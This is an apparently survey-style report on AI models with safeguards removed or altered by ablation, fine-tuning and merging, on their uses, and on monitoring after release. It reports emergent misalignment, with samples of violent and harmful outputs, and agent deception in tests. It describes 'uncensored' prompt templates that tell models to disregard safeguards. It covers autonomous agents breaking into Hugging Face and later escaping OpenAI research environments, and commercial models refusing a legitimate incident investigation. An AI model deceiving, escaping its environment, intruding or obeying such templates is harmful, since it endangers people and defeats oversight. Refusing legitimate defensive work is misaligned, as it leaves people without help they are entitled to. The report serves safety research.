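On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, history and medicine, the ablated model lost 1.42 points in the humanities and gained 0.48 in a group of miscellaneous subjects. The tester thought the overall drop in score could be a small loss of ability caused by the ablation or just noise.

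TruthfulQA asks questions for which a popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The ablated model did clearly worse on these. Arditi and colleagues had also found that ablation affected this test more than others. The questions may be close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, or ablation may make a model more likely to agree with popular beliefs. The second explanation would fit Fafuła's optimistic models, but nobody has tested whether the two effects have the same cause.

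This version of TruthfulQA measured the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed answers, without having it write anything. A model that assigns a higher probability to a common myth may be mistaken rather than dishonest, so TruthfulQA doesn't test whether a model lies. A mistaken model could still be as harmful as a dishonest one to a user who wants medical advice.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* states that modified models perform about as well as their originals on harmless tasks, but all 50 of its test requests were harmful. Its evidence on performance is that 0.6 percent of the modified models' answers were errors and 2.6 percent were nonsense, while the originals produced neither. These figures show that the modified models still wrote coherent text, but they would not reveal a drop of six points on a test of misconceptions.

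### Deception and shutdown

A limited search found no published test that compares how readily a refusal-ablated model and its original deceive or resist being shut down. Tests of these behaviors exist for ordinary models, and researchers could adapt them.

*Trilemma* (2026) placed AI agents in a simulated workplace where honesty could conflict with keeping a secret and finishing a job. One of its experiments used 100 agents running on five unmodified open-weight models. Under the standard instructions, 30 agents made false claims and 34 misled others in other ways. When the researchers added an instruction to be honest, the figures were 28 and 38, a difference that could be due to chance. In one run, an agent told colleagues it had begun preparing an assessment, although the records showed no preparation.

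Even with their refusals intact, about two-thirds of these agents deceived someone. To measure the effect of ablation, a researcher would therefore have to test both an ablated copy and its original, using many more agents. It would take roughly 700 agents running on each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in deception from 66 to 73 percent, which is about the size of the change in optimism that Fafuła found in Qwen.

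To test resistance to shutdown, a researcher could give the original and ablated models a long task, announce partway through that the system is about to be switched off, and record whether either interferes. The effect of ablation is hard to predict. An ablated model might be easier to switch off if resisting shutdown depends on the same signal as refusing a request, but it might be more likely to interfere if that signal also carries some of the model's caution.

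## Experiments on fine-tuned and merged models

Unlike refusal ablation, which makes one targeted edit, fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights until the model reproduces a set of examples, and many different adjustments can achieve that. If every example gives bad advice about car repairs, the model could match them by learning false facts about brakes, or by becoming more inclined to give bad advice on any subject. Someone who checks only its answers about cars won't know which has happened. Even without deliberately harmful data, fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as it did in the models released with *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring such changes.

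Nearly all the evidence comes from models that researchers made for experiments, often by training them on deliberately bad examples. It shows what further training can do to a model, but not how often it has those effects on the models people publish.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known example, which Betley and colleagues found by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a goal of taking over the world in answers on unrelated subjects, while a copy trained on secure code did not. Researchers now use "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

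The effect was less frequent than the headline figure suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 other prompts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for ten quick ways to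 make money, a copy trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The researchers also mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only when 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. They warn that smaller shares might be enough in other cases. An internal signal associated with misalignment had already risen at 5 percent bad examples, when the model still passed every behavioural test. A hobbyist who collects training data from the internet could therefore include enough bad material to shift a model slightly without seeing any sign of it.

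OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to answer every request, after filtering refusals out of the training data. The model resembles a fine-tune with its safeguards removed, although it never learned to refuse in the first place. Before the researchers trained it on any wrong advice, it scored 7 percent on their measure of misalignment, partly because it suggested suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. They think this probably came from the training to be helpful at all costs, and further training on harmless human-written data made the misalignment worse. This is the most direct evidence that training a model never to refuse can change how it treats people who ask for nothing harmful.

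When the researchers then fine-tuned this version on wrong advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did, so refusal training had offered no protection. But when they trained another OpenAI model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning instead of examples, the version without refusal training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one.

### Which models change

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of the insecure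 code from the general degradation that any fine-tuning can cause.

The researchers trained every copy twice, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random details of training. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned in only one run, and the remaining seven never did (one sentence of the paper says six). Two people could therefore fine-tune the same Llama model on the same file and get models with different dispositions, so even a complete record of which models were derived from which would not predict how each one behaves.

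Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect and produced misalignment in all 12 models. Part of this effect came from direct learning, because many test sentences concerned harm and safety, which the medical examples also covered. Only seven models also became less truthful on general questions.

In both experiments, larger models changed more, with a correlation between size and misalignment of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. Small models can also become misaligned, which matters because many safeguard-removed models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and between 27 and 35 percent of its answers to other questions were misaligned. For small models, the kind of training data seems to matter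 more than the exact size.

### The same score for different behaviour

Most of these studies reduce a model's misbehaviour to one percentage. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery, discrimination, invented facts and help with weapons of mass destruction. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment, for a total of 104 fine-tunes. They used 3,202 test items, but tested each fine-tune only on items outside the subject of its training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly changed.

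Some models behave badly in certain ways even before fine-tuning, so EMERGE measures how much of the remaining room for deterioration a model has used up. If a behaviour occurred at rate r₀ before fine-tuning and r₁ afterwards, the shift is

(r₁ − r₀) ÷ (1 − r₀).

A model whose rate of deceptive answers rises from 60 to 80 percent therefore has a shift of 0.5. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.217 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.197 for Qwen3-32B. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen an effect that begins above 200 billion. Qwen3.8-27B had a shift of just 0.001, but it may not be immune, because the fine-tuning method left parts of its unusual architecture unchanged.

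The researchers also put Betley's eight questions to all 104 fine-tunes. The resulting score was a good guide to how much a fine-tune had changed overall, but not to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. The median of each pair's largest difference was 0.28, four times what the researchers got by testing one fine-tune on different samples of items. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

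Many of the identical pairs probably scored zero, so the finding partly reflects how much eight questions miss. The pairs could also differ in both source model and training data, which makes it hard to tell which caused the different behaviour. Each combination was trained only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that some would give different results if trained again. The worst-scoring fine-tunes had very similar profiles, perhaps because most of their behaviours had already deteriorated, leaving little room for differences.

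### Shared parts inside the models

Haseeb and Tahir looked for common causes inside their three Qwen fine-tunes. They examined attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Of 368 heads, they picked the five in each model that pushed its internal state furthest towards misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three models.

To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers replaced the output of each model's five heads with the output of the same heads in the original Qwen model. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

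| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving the heads' output from one fine-tune to another had a similar effect on which answers the model was more likely to give. The experiment used only nine prompts, but the differences were large for two of the three models.

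This seems to conflict with EMERGE. If misalignment always runs through the same components, one would expect a few recurring kinds of misbehaviour instead of many profiles. But Haseeb and Tahir's models all had the same source and had learned from bad advice in a similar question-and-answer format.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, calculated the internal direction associated with misalignment in several fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B and found that the directions were no longer similar when the training data were less alike. The directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Erasing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but erasing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.3 percent.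 A repair designed for one kind of misaligned fine-tune could therefore make another kind worse.

The recurring kinds of misalignment may thus correspond to kinds of training data. Models can also share an internal cause and still behave differently. Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature they call a "toxic persona" was active in every misaligned model they examined. Other features, including several for sarcasm, were also active, and their strength depended on the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Running EMERGE on Haseeb and Tahir's three models would directly test whether models with the same active heads also have similar profiles.

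Li and colleagues dispute the idea that these models have taken on an evil character. They found that a fine-tune misbehaved most on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between misbehaviour and distance from that data. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern like this. A persona that applied everywhere should not weaken when the subject changes. But this doesn't rule out a milder version of Wang and colleagues' account, in which the feature exists and some prompts activate it more than others.

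These results place a population of modified models between the two cases in the example of 1,000 systems. Models fine-tuned from the same source model on similar data may well fail together. Fine-tuning on different data could make failures more independent even within one family, and counting families would not capture that difference.

### Reversing the change

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o copy that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on correct answers. After 35 training steps of four examples each, 0.1 percent of its test answers were still misaligned if the new examples were secure code, and 0.5 percent if they were good health advice. Since so few examples were enough to repair the model, the results suggest that the training on insecure code had not destroyed its earlier behaviour.

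On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps of repair. The copy repaired with health advice, a subject unrelated to the insecure code, also remained more likely to write such code than the copy repaired with secure code. Training on health advice had mainly suppressed the broader misbehaviour.

Stopping training sooner can prevent some of the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping before misalignment appeared would have preserved at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. This was never possible for models trained on medical advice, because misalignment appeared much earlier.

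Neither remedy guarantees a safe model. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, a Qwen3-235B copy from early in training did about as badly as the fully trained one. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some remedies only hid the misalignment, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved in particular contexts. A hobbyist who checks only whether a model still refuses would have no reason to try either remedy.

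### What a merge keeps

Suppose two people fine-tune the same source model and a third averages their weights. The result is

merged model = source model + ½ × (change A + change B).

Each change is half as large as before, but a very large change may still determine how the merged model behaves, while the effect of a small one may disappear. If the second hobbyist in Tern's history used an equal average, the merge undid half of the first hobbyist's ablation. Whether the merged model then refuses a request depends on how strong the refusal signal has to be to trigger a refusal. The hobbyist could find that out only by testing the model.

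Early research on model merging focused on the danger from a misaligned parent model. Hammoud and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues tested how merging affects two different safety skills in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026). They trained one copy of Google's Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful a medical request is and another to refuse harmful requests disguised as harmless ones, then merged the two using four common methods.

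| Model | Harm graded correctly | Disguised attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Four merged models | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% | 72.9–81.0% |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refusals, even though one of their parents refused almost nothing, but they lost most of the ability to grade harm. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weight changes, because training to refuse had altered each layer four to five times as much as the other parent's training had. The refusing model had also trained on about 29 times as many examples as the other parent. When the researchers cut its data to match, refusals in the merged models fell to between 29 and 69 percent, but the grading mostly did not recover. The size of the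 changes therefore explains part of the result, but probably not all of it.

The experiment used only one pair of very small models, and neither parent had lost its refusals through ablation. Still, the result suggests that a merged model can refuse requests even when one of its parents does not, and that it can pass a refusal test after losing a finer kind of judgement.

Merging a model with its base model may also weaken safeguards. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging instruction-trained Gemma and Qwen models with their base models lowered their scores on a toxic-language test towards those of the base models, while their scores for hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This claim is plausible for knowledge, since averaging adds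 no new facts, but two tests can't establish it for behaviour.

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that none of its parents had, and may be easier to jailbreak. A merged model therefore needs its own safety tests, even if its parents have been tested.

### Auditing the models people publish

Han and Takahashi's *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) comes closest to testing a sample of community fine-tunes, and a limited search found no broader audit. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small source models on Hugging Face. They filtered these by keyword, had a language model score how well each remaining one was documented, and then chose a varied group by hand. Their main results cover seven fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. They compared each with its source model on 15 public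 tests of harmful compliance, help with cyberattacks, needless refusal and general ability.

The largest average loss was 9.5 points, in Llama's general ability, while Qwen fine-tunes refused harmless requests much more often. Han and Takahashi report that Llama's score on harmful compliance fell by an average of 4.9 points, but their average includes Llama's base model, which the community didn't make. Without it, the decline is about 3.1 points. The Qwen models became very slightly safer on average.

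Individual models varied widely around these averages, and a maker's aim is evidently a poor guide to the result. One Llama fine-tune lost 14 points on harmful compliance and another gained 6. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen fine-tune for programming, lost 13 points, while one called "hh_harmful" lost fewer than 3. An ablated Llama copy lost only 2. The Qwen fine-tune with the largest gain, 18 points, also did 30 points worse on needless refusals, so it had probably become more reluctant to answer in general.

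Han and Takahashi tested eleven small, well-documented models, which can't represent the thousands on Hugging Face, and did not measure traits such as deception. Other audits mostly start from better-known models. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) covers 21 instruction-tuned models, including several generations of Llama and Qwen and some built for regional languages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models trained for step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe answers 54 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 22 percent for small ordinary assistants. The comparison did not pair each reasoning model with the model it was derived from, so the reasoning training may not account for the whole difference.

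A proper audit would start from the roughly 4,000 safeguard-removed models that are not compressed copies. Auditors would group these by family, size, method and maker, then draw models at random within each group so that a few prolific accounts did not make up most of the sample. They would separately sample the most downloaded models, since these reach the most people, and add some compressed copies to check whether compression changes behaviour. They would test each model and its source with the same template and settings, and do the same for each merged model and all its parents.

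*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an automated auditor useful questions to ask about a fine-tuned model: whether it refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to cause real harm, whether it responds harmfully to harmless requests, and whether any misalignment spreads beyond one subject. For distributed risk, auditors would add EMERGE's eight behaviours, resistance to shutdown and a test of general ability. Some questions should be close to the subject of the training data, where Li and colleagues found the most misbehaviour. Repeating the tests on the same model would show how much of the variation is noise. If derivatives of one source still differed as much as derivatives of different sources, knowing a model's family would be little help in predicting its disposition.

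The number of models to test depends on how rare a trait the auditors hope to find. If k of the 4,000 models have it, a random sample of n misses all of them with a probability of about

(1 − n/4,000)^k.

If 40 models, or 1 percent, have a trait, a sample of about 290 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only four models, or 0.1 percent, have it, the same chance requires a sample of about 2,100, more than half the population. The tests must also detect the trait whenever it is present, and eight questions were not enough to detect the changes caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

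## How the modified models are used

The companies that publish open-weight models have no idea how people use them, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). Download counts don't show what anyone did with the file. Researchers have therefore looked for public traces: application code on GitHub, computers that answer requests from strangers, and advertisements on websites and criminal forums. These traces don't reveal people who run a model privately at home.

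### Applications on GitHub

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs searched GitHub and Hugging Face using 59 model names, 37 phrases that describe applications and 21 topic tags. It also searched in Chinese and Japanese and went through the pages of particular accounts. This produced 44,705 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a model with its safeguards removed.

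About 37 percent of these applications are general chatbots. Cybersecurity tools and programs that process documents each make up 16 percent. The rest include role-play, storytelling and coding tools. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that requires the safeguards to be removed. It called the other 75 percent ambiguous because they could serve good or bad purposes.

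The last part of the definition of "malicious" is broad. The survey contains at most 266 cybersecurity tools and malware generators, so at least 145 of the 411 labeled malicious must be something else. Some may be for fraud, but others may only write pornography, and no human checked the sorting.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower share in 2025. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub repositories and agreed on 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most of these benign and 14, or 6 percent, malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling. One imitates Hitler and runs on a fine-tune of Pythia-410M, a small base model that never had safeguards to remove. The two studies used different search terms and ideas of what counts as malicious, so the 25 percent is a rough estimate at best.

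Most of the applications in 10a Labs' survey seem to have few users. The surveyed applications had just over 11,600 stars, or bookmarks, in total, which is about seven each. One of the more popular malicious ones, with 201 stars, is a hacking assistant whose maker also offers a malware generator. Both run on the same publicly available model, from which someone else had already removed the safeguards. 10a Labs notes that the maker did not modify the model further, and that the tools are malicious because of their prompts, their interface and the other software connected to them.

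### Why one line of models dominates

Dolphin, a series of fine-tunes by one prolific maker, powers 499 of the applications, or 30 percent. The series is built on source models from several developers, including Meta and Mistral AI. It is therefore not a model family in the sense used for Llama or Qwen, and two applications that run on Dolphin may have quite different source models.

10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to Ollama, a free program that downloads models and runs them on the user's computer. Ollama's own catalogue includes Dolphin, so a programmer can add the model to an application with one command. About 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14 percent mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

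The timing also suggests that ease of installation mattered more than the number of models. People created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama's catalogue matured, months before the automated tool for refusal ablation set off a surge of new models in November. If a larger supply of models had caused the growth in applications, the surge should have come first. A programmer who wants a chatbot that never refuses needs only one working model, so thousands more add very little.

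This explanation is incomplete because 10a Labs did not compare these applications with ones built on ordinary models. If the latter multiplied just as quickly in 2025, the cause may have been a general boom in AI programming. Searching by model name also finds famous models most easily, which would favour Dolphin. The survey ended in early March 2026, perhaps too soon for the new models to have had much effect.

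Dolphin's lead is smaller when measured by popularity. The producer that made Fafuła's two ablated copies supplies the models for only 109 applications, but these have 4,264 stars, or about 39 each, compared with fewer than five each for all the others. Many of this producer's better-known applications are Chinese-language chat apps. If the optimism Fafuła measured also appears in conversation, their users would be among the people most likely to encounter it.

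### Computers that answer strangers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and many have done so, deliberately or not. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports a search for these computers by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps the internet. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 computers, or "hosts", in 130 countries.

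| Hosts | Approximate number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Observed at least once | 175,000 | 100% |
| Observed exactly once | 63,000 | 36% |
| Observed more than 100 times | 23,000 | 13% |
| Advertised tool calling | 84,000 | 48% |
| High capability, online 87% of the time on average | 5,000 | 3% |
| Visible "uncensored" prompt template | 201 | 0.1% |

The core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for nearly 76 percent of the observations. Most of the others appeared only intermittently. Some of these may have been counted twice, since internet providers often change the addresses of home connections.

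Tool calling lets a model use other software, for example to run code or search a folder. SentinelLABS takes the 48 percent as a sign that owners are connecting models to larger systems. But a host advertises only that its model supports tool calling, and the owner may never have connected a tool. If the owner has connected one and set no password, a stranger could tell the model to read the owner's files or act through the owner's accounts. SentinelLABS considers this the most severe risk it found.

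Although the hosts are scattered, the models they run are concentrated in a few families. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 ranked first, second and third by number of observations, hosts and days online. About 72 percent of the formats the researchers saw were 4-bit compressed versions, and a single 4-bit format appeared on 48 percent of hosts. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how models in that format handle certain text could affect a large part of the network at once. Llama, Qwen and Gemma also lead among the safeguard-removed models on Hugging Face, so the two groups of models probably share many inherited weaknesses.

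### Prompts that switch off safeguards

The researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The researchers judged that 7.5 percent of the readable prompts could enable harmful activity. Those prompts belonged to about 1.9 percent of all the models they observed. The harmful share among the unreadable prompts could be higher or lower.

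At least 201 hosts used a standard prompt template labelled "uncensored", which tells the model to disregard its safeguards. Reuters wrote that the researchers had found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the guardrails, probably referring to the same hosts. But a prompt template does not change a model's weights. It works like a jailbreak saved in the settings. The model may still refuse, and its normal behaviour returns if the owner deletes the template.

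A model with ablated refusals doesn't need such a prompt, so a host running one could look ordinary. The 201 hosts therefore can't serve as a count of safeguard-removed models. Some may run models with intact weights, and an unknown number of other hosts may run modified ones.

As far as the published results show, most of the 175,000 hosts run ordinary open-weight models. The names of the model families don't quite prove this, because a Llama model with its safeguards removed still belongs to the Llama family. Computers that use Ollama's default setting don't appear in the scan, and neither does a laptop that runs offline, like the student's in the story of Tern. The scan gives a good picture of carelessly configured machines, but nobody knows how many computers run models with their safeguards removed.

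### Criminal markets

Criminals use the open hosts. The Hacker News describes an investigation by Pillar Security into a group that scans the internet for AI servers without passwords, tests the quality of their answers, and sells access to them at a discount. The servers' owners pay for the electricity and hardware. Pillar Security traced the operation to a single named offender. The group is stealing computing power, which works just as well when the models still have all their safeguards.

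Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for words from the names of uncensored models they had identified. They filtered the results and read the remaining 32 listings, which mentioned 61 models. Twenty promoted finished applications. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the malicious chatbots that criminals sell. Someone who can build one for free has little reason to pay for a subscription, and when people build their own, there is no seller for the police to arrest.

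WormGPT, the most notorious product in these listings, was advertised as running on GPT-J-6B, another base model. It is therefore evidence that criminals want models that don't refuse, but not that they depend on people who remove safeguards. The sample is also small, at thirty-two listings. Lin and colleagues documented what sellers offered and users recommended, but did not trace a fraud or an intrusion to one of these models. Sellers on criminal forums often exaggerate, and some of the products may barely work.

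### Services that sell access

Many people use modified models through web applications, without installing them. Lin and colleagues found 853 web applications that advertised uncensored AI, and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They read settings pages and user discussions and examined network traffic to learn which models these 188 ran on. They identified the models behind 65 of them, and 52 of those 65 used at least one model that they classed as uncensored.

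Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of the 52 applications. Fifteen offered uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual storytelling. Some offered more than one of these. Roughly 71 percent also let users choose a model with safeguards or a closed one such as GPT-4o. Twenty-five broke the licence of a model they used by charging for it.

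The role-play service Muah.AI had more than 14,000 active users and sold memberships for between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. It ran on two Dolphin models under new names, which hid their origin from customers. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts that said they had paid, and treat this as a minimum. Journalists had reported that some of the service's role-play prompts involved the sexual abuse of children, which is the clearest case of serious abuse in the study. Muah.AI was in a position to see this abuse. It bans such prompts and had begun to remove them, but users reworded them to get around the ban.

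Venice.ai, a more conventional business, sells uncensored models alongside mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 10a Labs counted 144 models in its range. The model Venice.ai commissioned from Dolphin's maker reportedly refuses 2.2 percent of requests. A similar product costs $0.20 per million tokens of input, so price is hardly an obstacle. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use Venice.ai's service or the commissioned model, including coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT. Other applications reach people with no technical skill through the messaging service Telegram, which 110 applications in the survey mention.

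These services are also starting to offer much larger models. Abliteration, the start-up that SC Media reported on, sells access to a refusal-ablated version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The start-up promises that its version never refuses a request and says it will do offensive hacking work that other models won't, but a spokesperson said it will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

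The company claims on its website that the edit changes only refusals. Fafuła's results give reason to doubt this, because two ablated models also changed their stock calls. According to SC Media, the AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compares such models to sociopaths. But a sociopath has aims of his own, and removing a model's refusals does not give it any.

### Legitimate uses

Abliteration's co-founder argues that defenders of computer systems need to quickly reproduce what attackers do. SC Media reports that some security firms find modified models valuable for advanced red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Others prefer to fine-tune an existing model.

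This demand stems from complaints about over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Gizmodo reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, many customers complained that it refused innocent questions about biology and cybersecurity. Krell, a practitioner at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still uses the older Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis.

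OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give selected security professionals access to their most capable models for this purpose. A company in such a programme has less need for a modified model. The programmes do little for a small firm that hasn't been accepted, or for anyone whose data must stay on site.

Researchers also use modified models. Sokhansanj, Fafuła and Reblitz-Richardson needed them to measure the effects of removing refusals. Someone testing a filter for harmful text also needs samples of such text, which a model that refuses to write it can't provide.

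Fiction is probably the largest legitimate use, though it is difficult to separate from abuse in the studies. Novelists need to write villains, and a model that responds with warnings about violence is little help. Lin and colleagues count all sexual role-play as malicious, but it is legal in most democracies for an adult to exchange erotic messages with a program. Without adult role-play, their list of malicious web services would be much shorter, though it would still include the material involving children and the ten applications that help with hacking.

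### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face encountered over-refusal while investigating an intrusion into its own internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to a group of AI agents working without human direction, which left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first sent the log to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

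Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen passwords in the log never left the company. The company advises others to have such a model tested and ready before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The model in this case had probably kept its safeguards, so the case is weak evidence that defenders need models without them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) identifies the file as a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 published by the chip maker NVIDIA. The copy was a derivative of the original model, but neither account mentions any removal of refusals. noze also names Claude Opus and Fable as the commercial models that had blocked the work.

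An ordinary open-weight model was therefore enough, probably in part because it ran without the separate filters that commercial providers use. GLM-5.2 may also never have been trained to refuse requests to analyse the log of a past attack. Either way, the case supports publishing weights but gives very little reason to remove safeguards.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model the attackers had used, and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that they were frontier models taking an internal test of their hacking ability. It would therefore have been wrong to blame the intrusion on a safeguard-removed model from Hugging Face's own site.

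### People with tools, or systems acting alone

In almost all the uses of modified models that researchers have documented, people are using them as tools. A chatbot answers when somebody types. The role-play services have paying customers, the forum listings have sellers, and the group that resells stolen computing power has an owner who collects the money. A program that processes documents may run all night without supervision, but someone gave it the task.

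The Hugging Face intrusion is the only clear case of autonomous activity in this evidence, and it involved a developer's models in that developer's own test. Attackers may copy the method. OpenAI's security lessons include a warning that hostile actors could use autonomous groups of agents. To do this with open-weight models, an attacker would need sufficiently capable ones, and a refusal-ablated GLM-5.3 is a far more plausible candidate than a 7-gigabyte model on a laptop.

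The 5,000 most capable and reliable hosts in the scan are the most likely place for such agents to be running unnoticed. SentinelLABS and Censys examined how the hosts were set up, not what they were doing, so they could not have distinguished an agent working by itself from a customer-service bot. The lack of published reports of autonomous agents is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Companies that host modified models could produce better evidence by checking their logs to see whether requests come from people or from programs that keep running by themselves. None of the services described here is known to have published such data.

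## What can be corrected after release

Companies that host modified models could check their logs and shut down anything that worried them, but nobody can do that for a copy on a private computer. How much this matters depends on what repairing a model involves. In 2026, OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of bringing its own models back under control.

### Repairing a hosted model

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what else could resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it concluded that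 Astra, an unreleased model, might have a critical level of hacking ability, and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The monitoring starts with small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. If everything works, a serious breach should last about an hour at most after the system first detects it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

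These controls did not prevent a second incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that in September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October.

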